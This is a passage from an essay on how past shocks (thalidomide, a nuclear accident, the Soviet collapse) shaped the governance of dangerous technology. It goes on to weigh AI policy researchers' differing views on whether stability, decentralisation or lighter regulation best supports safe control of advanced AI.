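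Russia's recovery thus allowed it to pay for its own security but also made it less willing to accept help or inspection. A temporary programme should end when the host can take over, so this was not necessarily a failure, but outsiders could no longer see whether Russia was maintaining the equipment. In *Comments on the Russia Case*, Tobey (2012) warned that security systems deteriorate if nobody sustains them. He also noted that six of the nine countries with nuclear weapons had undergone a coup or other regime change in the previous hundred years, though some of these changes came before they had the weapons. He concluded that governments should prepare for instability even in countries that look strong, because a crisis leaves little time to plan.

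### What the successes had in common

The drug law, INPO and Nunn-Lugar all built on expertise that had survived the shock. The FDA still had its scientists, the nuclear companies still had their engineers, and Russia still had most of its weapons specialists. This suggests that shocks that embarrass a regulator are more likely to strengthen control than shocks that scatter its staff. Thalidomide even raised the FDA's standing, because Kelsey had kept the drug off the market.

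Each reform also had a source of funding. Drug companies bore most of the cost of new trials, nuclear companies funded INPO, and the American defence budget funded Nunn-Lugar. Congress could draw on years of hearings and a draft bill for the medicines reform, and on a recent study of Soviet weapons for Nunn-Lugar. INPO had less preparation, because the industry designed it in the months after the accident.

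Time before the next shock helped as well. American nuclear companies had years to build up INPO without another serious accident at home. Russia had less time before its currency collapsed in August 1998. Visitors then reported that guards at some nuclear sites had left their posts to look for food, and that unpaid electricity bills threatened the power supply to alarms.

These features do not guarantee success. After the atomic bombings of Japan in 1945, the United States had surviving experts, ample money and, by March 1946, a detailed proposal for an international authority to control all dangerous nuclear work. It also had time, since the Soviet Union did not test a bomb until August 1949. The plan still failed because the United States would not give up its bombs until inspections were working, and the Soviet Union would not accept inspections until it did. Better preparation could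 not have solved this commitment problem.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration's ergonomics standard also had ample staff and a finished text, but Congress cancelled it. In Russia, money and expertise were not enough to gain access to the military's biological laboratories without the government's consent. In all these failures, somebody had both the power and a reason to block the reform. By contrast, the drug companies lost that power for a few weeks in 1962, and Russia had reason to cooperate in the 1990s because it needed the money.

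So the cases qualify step 3 more than they refute it. Control improved because people with a plan used the shock to make a deliberate change, not because a random change happened to help. In the Soviet case, the shock did serious harm before they could act. The cases are also not a fair sample of disasters, because successful reforms are easier to remember than missed opportunities. A fair test would start with a list of disasters and count how often control improved.

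### Does cooperation need stability?

AI policy researchers disagree about what such cases imply for the pace of change. David Manheim argues that cooperation depends on rules that stay the same long enough for people to learn them. People can cope with chance if they know the odds, as they do with dice, but they struggle when they no longer know which rules apply.

In a standard example from game theory, two countries each gain 3 points a year while both respect an agreement. One that cheats gains 5 points that year, but the agreement then collapses and both get 1 point a year afterwards. Each year, the game has a chance *q* of continuing unchanged into the next. Respecting the agreement is worth 3/(1 − *q*) in total, and cheating is worth 5 + *q*/(1 − *q*), so respecting it is worth at least as much as cheating only if *q* is at least one half. If a new technology seems likely to change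 the game within a year, even countries that would both prefer to cooperate have reason to cheat first. If they cannot estimate *q*, each has to worry that the other's guess is below one half.

INPO fits this account because its members expected to run reactors alongside one another for decades, so they had good reason to keep cooperating. But a change in the strategic situation can also help. The Soviet collapse allowed American officials to pay for the destruction of missiles that had been aimed at the United States.

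Manheim supports building more housing, energy and transport, whose effects are fairly predictable, but distinguishes these from technologies such as advanced AI that could change many conditions at once. He thinks building AI smarter than humans should require broad public agreement, but he puts more hope in shared norms of caution than in expert planning.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, worries more about control itself. She borrows the writer Virginia Postrel's 1998 distinction between *dynamism*, a world of constant experiment and competition, and *stasis*, a world that values stability and central control. Toner thinks that many people concerned about AI safety lean towards stasis, for example when they assume that fewer AI projects would be better or try to keep powerful models in few hands. She accepts that AI could cause a catastrophe, but argues that preventing it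 by concentrating power on a massive scale would take away the freedom to experiment and correct mistakes that makes a good future possible.

Soviet nuclear security supports her argument. It depended on a powerful central state that restricted where people could live and travel, and it looked strong until that state disappeared. Because the police were so effective, nobody had felt much need to keep accurate inventories. But dynamism did little for security in the United States, where private companies could choose their own precautions and left plutonium unguarded at night.

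### The harm that bureaucracy does

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI, adds that overgrown bureaucracy is itself a danger. In his view, bureaucracies spread responsibility so widely that nobody takes a stand, even against an obviously bad decision. He blames regulation for making nuclear power too expensive in the United States, especially the rule that radiation doses must be as low as reasonably achievable.

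The 1962 drug law shows how this could happen. An official who approves a harmful drug may face a public scandal, while one who delays a good drug rarely hears from the patients it would have saved. Hooper and Henderson point out that an agency judged only on preventing harm would do best to delay everything. Congress did not act decisively on complaints about slow approvals until 1992, 30 years after the law passed, when it let the FDA charge companies fees in return for faster reviews.

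Some of Ngo's evidence is weaker. He argues that the American economy has grown faster than Europe's mainly because it is more lightly regulated. Between 2000 and 2022, the American economy grew by about 55 percent and the European Union's by about 35 percent. But the American population grew by about 20 percent and the EU's by only 5 percent, so growth per person was almost the same, at around 29 percent. Ngo also calls for strong checks and balances, not simply less control, because he fears both that AI could let small groups do enormous damage and that it could concentrate power in a few hands.

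Better evidence could settle parts of this dispute. Manheim's view would gain support if agreements on fast-changing technologies broke down more often than similar agreements on slow-changing ones, even when the balance of power stayed the same. Researchers could also have groups play a repeated game whose payoffs change, sometimes at a known rate and sometimes without warning. If Manheim is right, cooperation should suffer most when the changes come without warning.

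If Toner is right, countries with several independent regulators should find and correct serious faults sooner than countries with one central authority, and emergency controls should tend to outlast their emergencies. Historians could check the second prediction by counting how many emergency controls ended on time.

As part of its current overhaul, the NRC has proposed replacing the radiation rule Ngo criticises with fixed thresholds, which may test his argument. If companies then build reactors faster and more cheaply while workers' doses and inspection findings stay about the same, the old rule was probably doing more harm than good. He was wrong to blame the rule if doses rise and construction costs hardly change.
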